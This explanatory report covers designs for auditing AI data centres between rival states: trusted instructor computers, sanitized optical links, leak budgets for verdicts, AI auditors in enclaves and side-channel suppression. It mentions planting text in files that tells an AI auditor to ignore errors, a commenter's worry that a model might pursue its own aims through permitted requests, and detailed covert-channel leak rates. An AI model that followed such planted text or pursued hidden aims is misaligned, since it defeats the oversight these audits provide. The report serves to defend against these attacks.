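A domestically made computer can still have flaws that a hacker could exploit. Engineers can prove mathematically that very simple hardware behaves as intended, but they can't do this for a modern AI chip with all its software, and replaying a large model requires such chips. Cankaya therefore divides each party's set into an instructor and an executor. The instructor is a small, simple computer that its owner trusts, while the executor is fast commercial hardware that nobody has to trust.

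Suppose the prover claims that a certain model produced a particular list of intermediate numbers while processing a certain text. The instructor gives the executor the model and the text but withholds the claimed numbers. The executor does the calculation, and the instructor compares the result with the claim. Withholding the numbers matters if, for example, a Chinese inspector uses American chips to check an American data centre. The chips may contain a back door that favours the prover, but they can't confirm a false claim if they never receive the claimed numbers.

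The executor must not receive the answer it is supposed to confirm. But in the fast replay method described earlier, it receives the whole logged text and calculates how likely each word was, so a rigged executor could report a high probability for every word. With that method, the prover would also have to commit to some intermediate numbers, which Cankaya lists as optional extra evidence, at the time of the original run.

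A rigged executor can still sabotage an audit by producing wrong results. It also handles readable data and could try to hide some of it in its results, so it should connect only to the instructor.

### TrustGuard as a precedent

The closest existing system Cankaya found is Princeton University's TrustGuard, described in *Architectural Support for Containment-based Security* (Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019). A simple chip called the Sentry sits between a fast, untrusted processor and all its outside connections, and lets a message out only if it results from the correct execution of approved software.

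The processor sends the Sentry a record of every step it takes. The Sentry repeats the arithmetic with its own circuits and uses cryptographic codes to check that nobody has changed the data in memory. It holds each outgoing message until it has checked all the steps that led to that message. The Sentry doesn't need the complicated circuits that make a processor fast, because the processor has already worked out what to calculate and in what order.

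Zhang and colleagues wrote their Sentry in 3,543 lines of hardware code, compared with 7,270 for a simple processor and between 15,450 and 22,827 for three faster ones. They built a prototype of the Sentry on an FPGA but measured the whole system's speed in simulation. With the Sentry running at half the processor's clock speed, programs ran about 15% slower and used 41% more energy. Checking delayed each step by an average of 56 nanoseconds.

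These results show that a small device can check a much more complex one, at least for a processor with a single core. AI chips do thousands of calculations at once, and a Sentry that followed all of them would need a connection with enormous bandwidth. Cankaya avoids this problem by replaying only a small random sample, long after the original run. He also replaces the single trusted Sentry with several instructors that different parties trust.

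Zhang and colleagues' TrustGuard excludes hidden signals in energy use, slow timing patterns and information conveyed by failures, which are some of the leaks that matter most in an inspection. The Sentry also can't check whether the approved software is safe. If screening software contained a deliberate leak, every uncompromised computer would carry it out correctly, and all three sets would agree. Both parties therefore have to examine and sign the software before the instructors accept it.

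### Output cross-checks

The prover has to assume that the verifier's devices will try to send out the prover's secrets. A splitter on their outgoing fibre therefore gives it a copy of everything they send, which it compares with its own calculation of what each message should have been. It calculates the hashes of network traffic from its own copy of the traffic, and it checks a verdict using its own set of computers, which has already processed the same input. Since a splitter reveals cheating but cannot stop it, the prover's re-emission equipment, described below, should hold each message until the comparison is complete.

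The comparison works only if each message has exactly one correct form, and digital signatures can break this rule. Cankaya wants the taps to sign their hashes so that the verifier knows where the hashes came from. In one widely used signature method, the signer picks a new 256-bit random number for each signature, and anyone who has the secret signing key can work out that number. The verifier has the key, so its device could replace the random number with a stolen encryption key, and the prover would see only a valid signature. The parties should choose a method that allows just one valid signature for each message, which the prover can check without the secret key.

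### Sanitized egress

Even when a message has the right content, the verifier's device could hide extra information in the light that carries it, for example by making some pulses 5% brighter than others or adding a faint second colour. The prover's copy might not reveal this, because the share of light that a splitter diverts can depend on the wavelength. Researchers have used this effect to attack a QKD system.

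The prover therefore receives the verdict with its own detector, converts it to an electrical signal and resends it with its own laser. This passes on only the ones and zeros, in pulses that are all alike. Unlike the Fort Fox diode, the prover's equipment has memory, so it can store each verdict and release it in a batch or at a random time. A fixed schedule is safer than random delays, which blur a timing signal without removing it.

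Now the verifier has reason to worry, because the prover could turn "fail" into "pass". A second splitter, placed after the prover's laser, returns a copy of the outgoing message to the verifier's device, which compares it with what it sent. The complete path is:

verifier's device → first splitter (copy to the prover) → prover's detector, memory and laser → second splitter (copy to the verifier's device) → outside.

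The prover must be the last to emit light, and the verifier's device must be able to see the result. The table shows what goes wrong if the parties change this arrangement.

| Change | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| The verifier's device sends the light that leaves the building | It can hide data in brightness, colour or timing |
| The second splitter comes before the prover's laser | The prover can alter the verdict without the device noticing |
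| The prover compares the message only after releasing it | A stolen secret gets out before anyone detects it |
| The verifier's device has a laser on its return fibre | It can send light out behind the prover's equipment |

The return fibre needs particular care because it bypasses the sanitizing step. Suppose the verifier's device shines a hidden 1-milliwatt laser into it. An even splitter sends half of this light back towards the prover's equipment. If 1% of that reflects, half of the reflection, or 2.5 microwatts, leaves the building. The return fibre therefore needs the same protection as the challenge link: a detector without a laser, an isolator and a way for the prover to monitor it. Cankaya allows for data diodes on this link and for monitoring them in the same way.

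The prover can still delay or withhold a verdict. The verifier will notice that a verdict is missing but won't know whether the cause was a fault or a deliberate act. The device inside also can't detect anything that happens between the second splitter and the verifier's office. To expose missing records, Cankaya suggests having the taps sign a running summary of all their hashes. If the prover dropped one hash, the next summary would not match the verifier's list.

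### What the design leaves open

Cankaya has not settled whether the verifier should have a computer in or near the facility or receive everything over a long cable. A nearby computer shortens the cable that guards have to watch but puts another of the verifier's machines close to the prover's secrets.

A related difficulty is that if the verifier's device detects that the prover has changed a verdict, its alarm has to travel through equipment the prover controls. The device could send a signed "all is well" at fixed times, so that silence would count as an alarm. But the device could also send a message by withholding that signal.

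Cankaya lists several problems as unresolved. The auditing environment needs electricity, and a power line can carry hidden signals in or out. Someone has to install the rival computers without getting a chance to tamper with them, and someone has to provide the device that turns the prover's data into light before the first splitter. He expects most of the links to work with parts already on the market, although the instructors may need specially designed FPGAs.

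Critics of the draft have mostly questioned whether finding a violation would have the effect that Cankaya expects. The auditing environment may need AI programs to read the records and judge whether an approved model was put to a forbidden use. One commenter on Cankaya's draft argued that these programs would flag many innocent records, and that a cheating prover could use the false alarms to persuade the verifier to ignore real ones. Suppose the software wrongly flags one honest record in 1,000. With 3,000 checks a day, the verifier would get about 90 false alarms a month, give or take ten. A prover that misused the model for one request in 10,000 would add only nine more, which would be hard to distinguish from the normal variation. Better replay doesn't help, because the computation is genuine and only its purpose is in dispute.

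Another commenter asked what happens if the prover is honest but its AI model is not. The model could pursue its own aims through permitted requests and answers, and every hash would still match. The threat of exposure might not deter it as it would a government. The commenter also worried that the prover seems to control too many of the rules, including how records are grouped and how many faults are acceptable.

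Like the Secure Gateway Device, these audits cannot reveal undeclared data centres. Data centres that train a model together raise a smaller version of this problem, because the data passing between them could also go to a hidden site. One commenter suggested checking that the hashes leaving one centre match those arriving at the other. Cankaya replied that recording so much traffic would be expensive, and that the verifier could instead sample the fibres at random, without the prover knowing which fibre it would choose or when.

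## How much a verdict can reveal

Even with a perfectly sanitized link, the verifier learns something about the facility from every verdict. A single "pass" reveals little, but a verifier that can ask thousands of questions of its own choosing could learn a great deal from the answers alone.

### An AI auditor with four answers

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes an audit in which an AI program reads the prover's private files and may answer the verifier only with True, False, Unsure or Error. Rowstron designed the system for questions of judgement, such as whether a program does what its developers say it does. Zero-knowledge proofs handle such questions badly because someone would first have to express the questions in exact mathematics.

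The auditor runs in an enclave, a protected part of a processor that signs a hash of its software. A session runs as follows:

1. The prover signs a ticket that limits the number of questions, for example to 40, and how often the auditor may consult the files for each question, for example 50 times.
2. The prover starts the auditor in the enclave. Both sides check the signed hash to confirm that it is the published program.
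3. The prover hashes every file and gives the auditor the list of hashes. If a file changes during the audit, its hash no longer matches and the audit stops.
4. The verifier sends a question, and the auditor lists, searches and reads files until it reaches an answer.
5. A simple filter blocks everything except the four permitted words.
6. The prover countersigns the answer, and the verifier receives a certificate.

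The auditor and the prover also keep a running hash of everything they exchange, so neither can later remove or change a step. At the end, the auditor encrypts a full log of its reasoning so that only the prover can read it. The prover could produce this log in court.

A dishonest prover can plant text in its files that tells the auditor to ignore errors. Rowstron sees no way to keep such text out, because the auditor has to read the files, and relies on the signed record to prove the attempt afterwards. But only the prover has a readable copy of that record. The record may deter a company that a court can order to open it, but it would hardly deter a government. The hashes show only that the files stayed the same during the audit, so a prover could also present a clean set of files and use a different one. Cankaya's network taps address this problem by committing the prover to its real traffic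 before any audit begins.

### What the tests covered

Rowstron's test computer had no enclave, so software simulated one. The auditor used Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a remote Google model, so parts of the files left the machine. Rowstron calls this a significant compromise and expects AI providers to offer models in protected hardware soon. A small model inside the enclave would avoid the problem but would be a weaker auditor. The tests therefore show how well the auditor judges files but don't measure the system's ability to keep them secret.

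Rowstron tried it on 21 computer science papers with public code. For each paper, a program acting for the verifier had to settle five questions, such as whether the code implements the paper and whether its cryptography is correct. It broke these down into an average of 38 smaller questions for the auditor. An audit took between 20 and 85 minutes.

The program concluded that 18 of the 21 sets of code fully implemented their papers. Rowstron looked at the three exceptions and thought the program's conclusions were correct. In one case, the code lacked almost everything the paper described. When the verifier received a randomly chosen wrong paper instead, the program correctly answered "no" every time to the two questions that compared paper and code.

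The other three questions were only about the code, so the wrong paper should not have affected the answers, but 18 of those 63 answers changed. Rowstron describes the changed answers as borderline cases. A company would have good reason to complain if it failed an audit on a borderline question that it would have passed on another day.

As a control, Rowstron gave Google's Gemini CLI, a programming assistant, full access to the papers and code. It disagreed with 11 of the 105 original answers, all on the three code questions. This is a weak control because the assistant came from the same company as the auditor's model and could see the audits' conclusions.

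### What 80 bits are worth

Each answer is one of four options and so carries at most log₂(4) = 2 bits. Rowstron therefore puts the limit for a session of 40 questions at 80 bits. Ten thousand questions would reveal at most 20,000 bits, about the size of a page of text.

The 80 bits revealed in one session are too few to reconstruct a 256-bit key, as Rowstron says, but four sessions would be enough. A random 12-character password has about 79 bits, so it could be revealed in a single session. With a 128-bit key, a verifier who has learned 80 bits can guess the other 48 in about three days at a billion guesses a second. The limit therefore has to cover the whole period in which a secret stays valuable, not just one session.

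The verifier could get 2 bits from every answer only by persuading the auditor to use the four words as a code, for instance "Unsure" for 10 and "Error" for 11. Ordinary yes-or-no questions yield at most 1 bit each.

The limit also leaves out two things the verifier can observe:

- **The time of each answer.** In Rowstron's tests, simple questions took between 16 and 126 seconds. If an answer can arrive at any second within 20 minutes, its timing can carry another 10.2 bits, which raises the limit for a session from 80 to 489 bits. Rowstron suggests always answering after a fixed time, such as 20 minutes, but did not build this. A session of 40 questions would then take over 13 hours.
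- **The length of the encrypted log.** The verifier receives a copy of the log and cannot read it, but its length shows roughly how much text the auditor examined. The prover could keep the log, or the auditor could pad every log to the same size.

### Why the next question matters

A verifier can learn much more from a few answers if it chooses each question after hearing the last answer. Suppose it wants to know how many chips a secret cluster has, and the number lies between 1 and a million. It asks whether the number is above 500,000, then whether it is above 250,000 or 750,000, depending on the first answer, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so 20 questions reveal the exact number. If the verifier had to choose 20 evenly spaced thresholds in advance, it could only narrow the number to a range of about 48,000, which gives it 4.4 bits of information instead of 20.

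The same method works for facts that are not numbers. A verifier could ask whether the code contains an unusual training method, then whether that method concerns the data, and so on. Ten such questions follow one path through a tree of possibilities. A list written in advance would need 1,023 questions to cover every path.

Fixing the list of questions in advance does not by itself lower the limit. A verifier could list a question for each of the 20 binary digits of the chip count and still learn the exact number. A fixed list does let the prover read every question and refuse ones like these. Rowstron mentions a version in which the prover approves each question first. But a prover that knows the questions can alter its files before the audit, so it should have to hand over hashes of its files before it sees the list.

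*Auditor-in-a-Box* (2026) puts an AI auditor in an enclave too, but both parties must first sign a plan that fixes the program, the instructions to the AI and the form of the result. In one proposed use, an outside evaluator examines an AI company's systems and builds an automatic check for a question such as whether the company trains on a model's written reasoning. The evaluator then receives one bit a week, and has to return regularly to make sure the check still covers the company's real systems.

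In the worked example, an AI company learns only how many of a user's conversations concern work and how many are personal. The company is allowed only one question because a second could reveal what a particular conversation was about. If 60 of 100 conversations concern work, and a second query returns 61 of 101, the company knows that the new conversation was about work.

Combining answers reduces how much they can reveal more than shortening them does. Rowstron's audits used an average of 38 answers, which could reveal up to 76 bits, to reach five conclusions. If the program that plans the questions also ran in the enclave and released only the conclusions, the limit would fall to about 10 bits. The parties could instead release a single "pass" if all five were satisfactory and "fail" otherwise, but after a "fail" the verifier wouldn't know which conclusion to look into.

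### Signalling by failing

Checking every answer before its release does not stop a leak if the receiver can tell when an answer fails the check. Attackers could disturb a device such as a smart card during a calculation and learn about its secret key from the wrong answer, so experts advised that cards check each answer and withhold wrong ones. Yen and Joye (2000), in *Checking before output may not be enough against fault-based cryptanalysis*, described an attack in which the attacker needs to know only whether the card produced a correct answer despite the disturbance.

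In a simplified example, a card always performs a certain step but uses the result only if the next bit of the key is 1. The attacker disturbs that step. If the card answers normally, the bit is 0, and if it reports an error, the bit is 1. Repeating this for every bit reveals the key, although the card never releases a wrong result.

In Cankaya's auditing environment, a verdict leaves only if three sets of computers agree. The verifier's set can deliberately disagree when a certain secret bit is 1, so the missing verdict reveals that bit to the verifier. Cankaya counts each deliberate fault as one leaked bit and wants the parties to agree on how many faults they will tolerate.

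A device can leak more than one bit per fault, because the timing of its faults can also carry information. If it produces a verdict every day for a year and may fail on up to five days, there are about 53 billion possible patterns of failure. That is enough to carry about 36 bits, or about 7 per fault.

### A leak budget for one year

Cankaya's scheme might check 3,000 records a day. If each check had its own pass-or-fail verdict, the verdicts could carry 1.1 million bits a year. That is far too much when even a few leaked bits could matter, so the parties would want to combine each day's or week's checks into one verdict.

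The table gives upper limits for three such arrangements. Under the loose rules, a verdict can be "pass", "fail" or "error", the verifier sees whether the computers needed up to three retries, and the verdict can leave at any second within an hour. Under the strict rules, the verifier doesn't see retries, the verdict leaves at a fixed time, and the audits halt at the fifth error in a year, or at the second error if the audits are weekly.

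| What the verifier can observe | Daily, loose rules | Daily, strict rules | Weekly, strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 365 bits | 365 bits | 52 bits |
| Errors | 214 bits | 36 bits | 10 bits |
| Retries | 730 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Release time | 4,312 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Total for the year | 5,621 bits | 401 bits | 62 bits |
| Time to leak a 256-bit key | 17 days | 8 months | 4 years |

Fixing the release time prevents the most leakage and places almost no burden on the parties. The verdict itself is then the largest remaining source, although a device that used it freely to leak information would report "fail" so often that an investigation would start within the first week. If the parties halted daily audits after a total of five verdicts other than "pass", the limit would fall from 401 bits to 41.

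The budget assumes that both sides have approved the software that screens the records. Different software could test the records for something else. If the verifier could install a program that fails any record mentioning a particular research project, a "fail" would reveal that the project exists, even though the verdict carried only one bit.

### Protected hardware in place of separate links

Some safety checks need more than short answers. Tlaie and Farrell argued in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) that outside evaluators have to understand what happens inside a model to find its hidden risks. In *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (May 2026), Alejandro Tlaie Boria of Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, proposed a way to give evaluators access to the model's internals.

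The AI company's model and the evaluator's tests run inside an enclave. A standard interface lets the evaluator measure the model's internal activity without seeing its weights, and software restricts and monitors what leaves the enclave. This software serves the same purpose as the splitters, isolators and re-emission in MIRI's design. The proposal includes three possible setups, which divide trust differently between the parties. It describes the protected hardware as ready for use, but nobody has yet fully built and tested the measuring interface.

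Controlling exports is harder here than in Agentic Witnessing. If one snapshot of a model's internal activity is 6,000 16-bit numbers, it holds 96,000 bits, as much as 48,000 of the auditor's four-way answers. The evaluator would have to analyse such snapshots inside the enclave and take out only a summary.

McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report a feasibility test on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, using eight Nvidia H200 chips. They write for Tinfoil, the company that supplied the protected computing platform. Protection slowed ordinary use of the model by 6.7%, and use with the measuring software attached by 33.4%. They attribute most of the difference to the measuring software making the processor send instructions to the AI chips one at a time, because protected hardware has to encrypt that traffic. An evaluator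 could easily tolerate this delay.

Others have already used enclaves for a real evaluation. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* (2026) describes how the evaluation group AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the model's responses. Google DeepMind (2026) says that such evaluations previously required one side to hand over its secrets. According to *Double Blind Evals*, models with trillions of parameters will need clusters of protected machines.

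The pilot protects a different secret than a verdict-only audit does. The evaluators were supposed to receive the model's responses, which can run to thousands of words.

The designs ask for different kinds of trust:

| Design | What both sides have to trust | Who else could cause harm | State of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Witnessing | The enclave's maker and the AI auditor's judgement | The remote AI provider, if the auditor uses one | Prototype with an imitation enclave |
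| Auditor-in-a-Box | The enclave's maker and an open AI model | Anyone who finds a text that misleads the model | Prototype in a real enclave, not secure enough for real users |
| Tlaie Boria's design | The enclave's maker and the export control | An evaluator who pieces together secrets from permitted measurements | Feasibility test on real hardware |
| Cankaya's design | Optical parts, and each side its own computers | Guards and inspectors | Not built |

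MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* describes the main attraction of enclaves, which it calls trusted execution environments. The chip itself can prove to the user what software is running, so the user doesn't have to take the operator's word for it. Rival states would still have to trust the chip's maker, and Cankaya does not expect them to.

The consequences of a failure also differ. An attacker who breaks the enclave can read the files and send them out at full network speed, so the 80-bit limit no longer applies. In Cankaya's design, an attacker who takes over the verifier's computer still has to get the data past the prover's equipment.

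### When a "fail" could be a fault

The less a verdict reveals, the harder it is to tell what caused it. A "fail" could mean that the prover cheated, that a disk lost some data or that the screening software misjudged an innocent record. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem and cites the overconfident intelligence about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous signs.

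Ignoring alarms is also dangerous, and a commenter on Cankaya's draft warned that frequent false alarms would encourage it. In the earlier example, the verifier got 90 false alarms and nine real ones a month, so the prover could truthfully say that 10 out of every 11 past alarms had been false.

A second check can improve these odds. If a different program confirms eight of the nine real alarms and only one in 20 of the false ones, the verifier is left with about 12 alarms a month, eight of them real. This works only if the two programs make different mistakes, and two AI models with similar training may well misread the same innocent record.

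*Auditor-in-a-Box* proposes an appeals process. The flagged party can correct a harmless error in the data, or suggest another question whose answer would clear it, for example by showing that what looks like a public figure's name is an internal product name. The enclave checks the appeal and releases only the outcome. The paper assumes that a wrongly accused party will always have evidence of its innocence, so the software can raise more alarms. That assumption seems too optimistic when a file is lost or a chip is broken, because the evidence may no longer exist.

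A dishonest party could also use appeals to find out what the software overlooks, so the proposal includes a public record of all appeals, with a summary of a few words for each successful one. The information in these summaries also needs a limit. If an AI model writes five tokens, each chosen from 200,000, the summary can carry 88 bits, more than a whole session of Agentic Witnessing. Choosing from a fixed list of 16 reasons would limit each summary to 4 bits.

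Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on steps of further disclosure but leaves the steps open, because they are partly a political matter. A sequence for one failed record might look like this:

| Step | What the verifier learns | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the check on other machines | Whether the record fails again | 1 |
| Name the type of failure | Missing data, wrong replay, disagreement or forbidden use | 2 |
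| Identify the record | Which of the day's 3,000 checks failed | 12 |
| Test the prover's explanation inside the facility | Whether the explanation holds | 1 |
| Show the record to inspectors | An answer of 2,000 tokens | 35,220 |

The first four steps reveal at most 16 bits and would probably settle most cases. The last step reveals so much that it gives the verifier a reason to make honest records fail. The parties could require that the third party's computers also find a violation before anyone sees the record.

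Setting a limit on errors also requires knowing how often equipment fails by accident. If one daily audit in 500 fails this way, an honest facility will reach five errors within a year about once in a thousand years. If one in 50 fails, it will reach five in 85% of years. Nobody can measure the real rate until someone builds the auditing environment.

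## Signals that bypass the link: radio, power lines, sound and coolant

A leak budget for the verdict link is of little use if a hidden radio can send the same secrets through the wall. Cankaya and colleagues write that their gateway works only if no other path leads out of the data centre, and they name radio, power lines and heat as possible paths. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys these paths and proposes defences that a verifier could add to an existing building. Cankaya wrote it in May after three weeks of research, using published experiments and his own calculations.

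The suspected sender is the prover, which owns the building and may have hidden equipment that a trained inspector would miss. As a covert adversary, it will use any gap that carries little risk of exposure. The receiver could be outside the building, or it could be in another rack, since a prover that wants to train a forbidden model may need to connect groups of chips that the verifier monitors separately.

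### Demonstrated and estimated rates

The table separates rates that experimenters have achieved from those that MIRI calculated or inferred.

| Path | Demonstrated | Estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | 300,000 bits/s at point-blank range, 100,000 through 15 cm of concrete | |
| Sound in air | 800,000 bits/s over 0.7 m, 180,000 over 6 m | |
| Sound in solids | 17.4 million bits/s through 6 cm of steel | |
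| Sound in coolant | 4 million bits/s across layers of steel and water | Well above hundreds of bits/s along a pipe |
| Electrical signals in power cables | 1,000 bits/s using software alone | Several million bits/s with hidden hardware |
| Electrical signals in coolant | | Hundreds of thousands of bits/s |
| Hidden optical fibre that senses vibrations | | Millions of bits/s |
| Magnetic fields | 40 bits/s through a metal cage | |

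Most of the demonstrations had better conditions than a hidden sender would have. The fastest experiment with sound in solids used clean, flat steel surfaces. Other researchers reached only 19,200 bits a second when they sent sound through two thin steel plates separated by 10 centimetres of fluid. The radio result is more worrying because the signal came from ordinary computer memory, which every server contains. Software can also send data over a power cable by varying how much electricity a processor uses. MIRI would therefore deal with radio and power cables first.

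The estimate for electrical signals in coolant is rough. MIRI calculates that a two-metre column of treated water could carry 1.5 million bits a second, but its own figures give about 1.1 million. It uses "hundreds of kbps" as its cautious estimate and warns that nobody has independently checked the calculation.

Someone could also carry data out by hand. A one-terabyte memory stick taken out once a year carries as much data as a hidden channel running all year at 250,000 bits a second. The technical defences therefore depend on guards, cameras and control over who enters.

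MIRI argues that signals can take only a limited number of physical paths and that a defender can cover them all. It calls this a strong claim and invites readers to find gaps in its list of paths.

### How noise limits a hidden signal

The Shannon–Hartley formula gives the highest rate at which any sender can transmit data without errors over a noisy channel:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N).

C is the limit in bits per second, B is the width of the available frequency band in hertz, and S and N are the power of the signal and of the noise at the receiver. A wider band lets the sender change the signal more often. A stronger signal lets the receiver distinguish more levels, so each change can carry more bits. Real equipment always stays below the limit.

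Suppose a verifier wants to hold a band of 1 gigahertz (a billion hertz) to 1 kilobit, or 1,000 bits, a second. Then

log₂(1 + S/N) = 1,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.000001

S/N = 2^0.000001 − 1 ≈ 0.0000007.

The signal has to be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise, or 62 dB below it. The next table shows the limit for other signal strengths in the same band.

| Signal compared with noise | Highest possible rate in a 1 GHz band |
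|---|---|
| 20 dB above | 6.7 billion bits/s |
| Equal | 1 billion bits/s |
| 20 dB below | 14 million bits/s |
| 40 dB below | 144,000 bits/s |
| 60 dB below | 1,400 bits/s |
| 80 dB below | 14 bits/s |

Weakening a signal a hundredfold, from 20 dB above the noise to the level of the noise, reduces the limit on its data rate by a factor of less than seven. Once the signal is well below the noise, each further 20 dB reduces the limit a hundredfold. A defender who only brings the signal down to the noise level therefore gains little. The limit never reaches zero, however weak the signal becomes.

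The verifier can improve the ratio by weakening the signal or by adding noise, and MIRI's design does both.

### Metal walls and their openings

Steel blocks radio waves very well. At 800 megahertz, the frequency used in the memory experiment, a wave loses about 9 dB for every 7 micrometres of steel, so a wall one millimetre thick would weaken it by more than 1,200 dB. Almost all the leakage therefore comes through doors, air vents, pipes and cables.

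MIRI proposes a sheet-metal enclosure around each group of eight racks. The enclosure would cover at least the four sides and the top, with metal sheets under the racks if the floor stays open. Air, water and cables would pass through channels with at least two right-angled bends. Metal sheets would also separate the racks inside.

Governments have shielded equipment in this way for decades, under the code name TEMPEST. SAME's *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire* traces the problem to the Second World War, when Bell Labs engineers found that electromagnetic signals from their encryption devices revealed patterns in the messages. A SCIF is a secure room in which US agencies and their contractors handle sensitive intelligence. The official construction rules, known as ICD 705, are in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management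 of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020).

A secure room may not be well shielded. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2*, published by In Compliance Magazine, explains that ICD 705 doesn't require any particular shielding performance. The US National Security Agency's NSA 94-106 standard requires 100 dB at 10 gigahertz. The article compares measurements from a room built to the NSA standard with those from a SCIF that had ICD 705 walls. The SCIF had radio-proof doors, power filters and treated pipe openings, which ICD 705 doesn't normally require, but it also had windows. On average, the SCIF weakened signals by at least 55 dB less than the NSA room, and by up to 80 dB less at some frequencies.

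A shortfall of 55 dB lets through about 300,000 times as much power. If a designer relied on the stricter standard to keep the limit at 1 kilobit a second in the earlier example but got the weaker room, the limit would rise to about 286 megabits a second.

In Compliance Magazine attributes much of this loss to ordinary building work. Builders drive screws through the shielding foil to attach the plasterboard, and plumbers and electricians may drill hundreds or thousands of holes in a shielded ceiling to hang their equipment. A single unfiltered cable can act as an antenna. Optical fibre doesn't conduct electricity, so it can enter through a narrow metal tube that blocks radio waves.

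MIRI cites existing 100 dB enclosures as evidence that strong shielding is possible, but acknowledges that this performance is hard to reach with AI racks, which need far more air, electricity and fibre than an office. Its enclosure may also lack a shielded floor, whereas Emersion Design's *Secure Design* (2026) describes TEMPEST protection as a continuous six-sided boundary. The two rivals would have to write their own standard, since NSA 94-106 is not public. They could test the result together using MIRI's suggestion that an inspector switch on a noise source inside the enclosure and measure how much gets out.

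### Noise that only the defender can subtract

A jammer, which is a transmitter that drowns out other signals with noise, would normally blind the verifier's own sensors too. MIRI describes two ways to avoid this.

In the first, the jammer pauses at unpredictable moments while a sensor listens. The pauses can be too short for a hidden sender to stop before the sensor picks up its signal. This is easier for sound than for radio, because sound takes about three thousandths of a second to travel one metre and radio takes about three billionths.

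In the second, the jammer runs all the time, and the sensor has the exact noise signal, so it can subtract the noise and monitor what remains. An outsider can't do the same because they can't predict the noise. MIRI cites an experiment with ordinary radios that reduced the jammer's noise by 39 dB.

That result is encouraging but does not meet the target by itself. Even if the sensor detects any signal stronger than the remaining noise, a sender can escape detection by staying 39 dB below the full noise and still send up to about 180 kilobits a second in a 1-gigahertz band. To cut that to 1 kilobit a second, the verifier needs another 23 dB, either from shielding or from sensors that find weaker signals by listening for longer.

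MIRI combines the two kinds of defence in one formula:

S/N ≤ (strongest undetected signal × share that passes the shielding) / jamming power.

Suppose a 1-milliwatt signal competes with a 1-watt jammer, and the shielding lets through one millionth of the signal. The signal is then 90 dB below the noise, and the formula gives a maximum rate of 1.4 bits a second. This is correct if the jammer's noise reaches the receiver at full strength, as it would if the jammer were pointed at a neighbouring rack behind a metal sheet.

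But MIRI places its jammers inside the enclosure, so for a receiver outside, the walls weaken the noise just as much as the signal. The signal is then only 30 dB below the noise and can carry at most about 1.4 million bits a second. The verifier could fix this with a second jammer outside the walls, but that could interfere with other people's radios. MIRI mentions that jamming may raise legal problems but doesn't address them.

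The sensors also worry the prover. Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* reports that researchers led by Han Jun of the South Korean university KAIST have shown that an antenna can pick up emissions from an AI chip through a wall and reveal the structure of the model it is running. The antenna worked from up to six metres away, according to Nanowerk's *Single antenna can steal AI model blueprints through walls* (2026). A verifier's antenna inside the enclosure would be much closer. Cankaya's system overview allows these sensors to send the verifier only an alarm, so the alarm line would need the same protection as a verdict.

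### Power cables, pipes and coolant

A metal enclosure doesn't stop a signal that travels along a wire. The usual remedy for power cables is a filter that passes mains current, at about 60 hertz, and blocks higher frequencies. But filters that handle large currents without wasting power also let through frequencies well above 60 hertz. Commercial TEMPEST filters typically leave a band of several thousand hertz open.

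MIRI calculates how much data could get through a 10,000-hertz band on each power cable. The limit is 10,000 bits a second if the signal is as strong as the noise, and about 67,000 if it is a hundred times stronger. A group of eight racks has 64 power cables, which together could carry between 640,000 and 4.3 million bits a second despite the filters.

MIRI would add noise to each cable and subtract it at a sensor, as with radio. It expects this to limit each cable to tens of bits a second. At 50 bits a second each, the 64 cables could still carry 3,200 bits a second, which would use up most of a 5-kilobit allowance, not counting radio or sound.

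Metal pipes can also carry electrical signals, so builders of secure rooms insert a non-conductive section where a pipe crosses the wall. DAVIS Construction's *ICD 705 RF Shielding Requirements* (2025) explains that such breaks keep radio signals from following the metal into the room. The water inside still forms a continuous path, so MIRI also wants to interrupt it by letting it fall through air into a transparent plastic tank inside the enclosure. This would break the path for sound and let inspectors see any cable hidden in the pipe. Electrically connecting the water in the tank to the enclosure would drain away electrical signals.

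The stream would have to break into drops, because an unbroken jet still connects the two bodies of water. The volume could also be a problem, because if eight racks give off a megawatt of heat and the water warms by 10 °C, about 24 litres have to fall through the tank every second. Pumps would then have to restore the pressure without drawing in air bubbles.

Sound in air is easier to stop. MIRI estimates that one metal panel weakens ultrasound by about 88 dB and that each right-angled bend in an opening removes another 15 to 25 dB. The verifier can keep vibrations from travelling through the building by separating the racks with air gaps and putting them on soft mounts. A plate of tempered glass under each rack would shatter if someone tried to drill up from a tunnel.

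### Light and hidden devices

Hidden signals can also leave through the official fibres, for example in a colour of light that the verifier's sensor doesn't detect. To block them, MIRI proposes re-emitting the light, as on the verdict link, but with the roles reversed. The verifier resends the light at the edge of an enclosure because it doesn't trust the prover's servers.

An enclosure needs a handful of such converters if its servers only run finished models, but hundreds if they train a model together. Where that is too expensive, MIRI suggests a sensor that switches between many fibres at random and looks for unusual light. The verifier could keep the sensor's exact abilities secret so that the prover wouldn't know which signals are safe to send.

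Inspectors can look for equipment that doesn't belong in a server, such as an ultrasonic transmitter or an extra antenna. They can also X-ray parts and compare the images with those of a genuine part. To find a device deep inside a rack, they may have to take the rack apart and destroy it. At MIRI's figure of $4 million a rack, destroying ten would cost $40 million. If one rack in a hundred contained a hidden device, inspectors would have less than a 10% chance of finding one among those ten, by the usual sampling rule.

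Inspectors could spend their money more effectively by destroying cheap components that make good hiding places. MIRI doesn't claim to know whether the inspector or the cheater would have the advantage, but it expects the prospect of an unlimited search in a foreign laboratory to deter many attempts to cheat.

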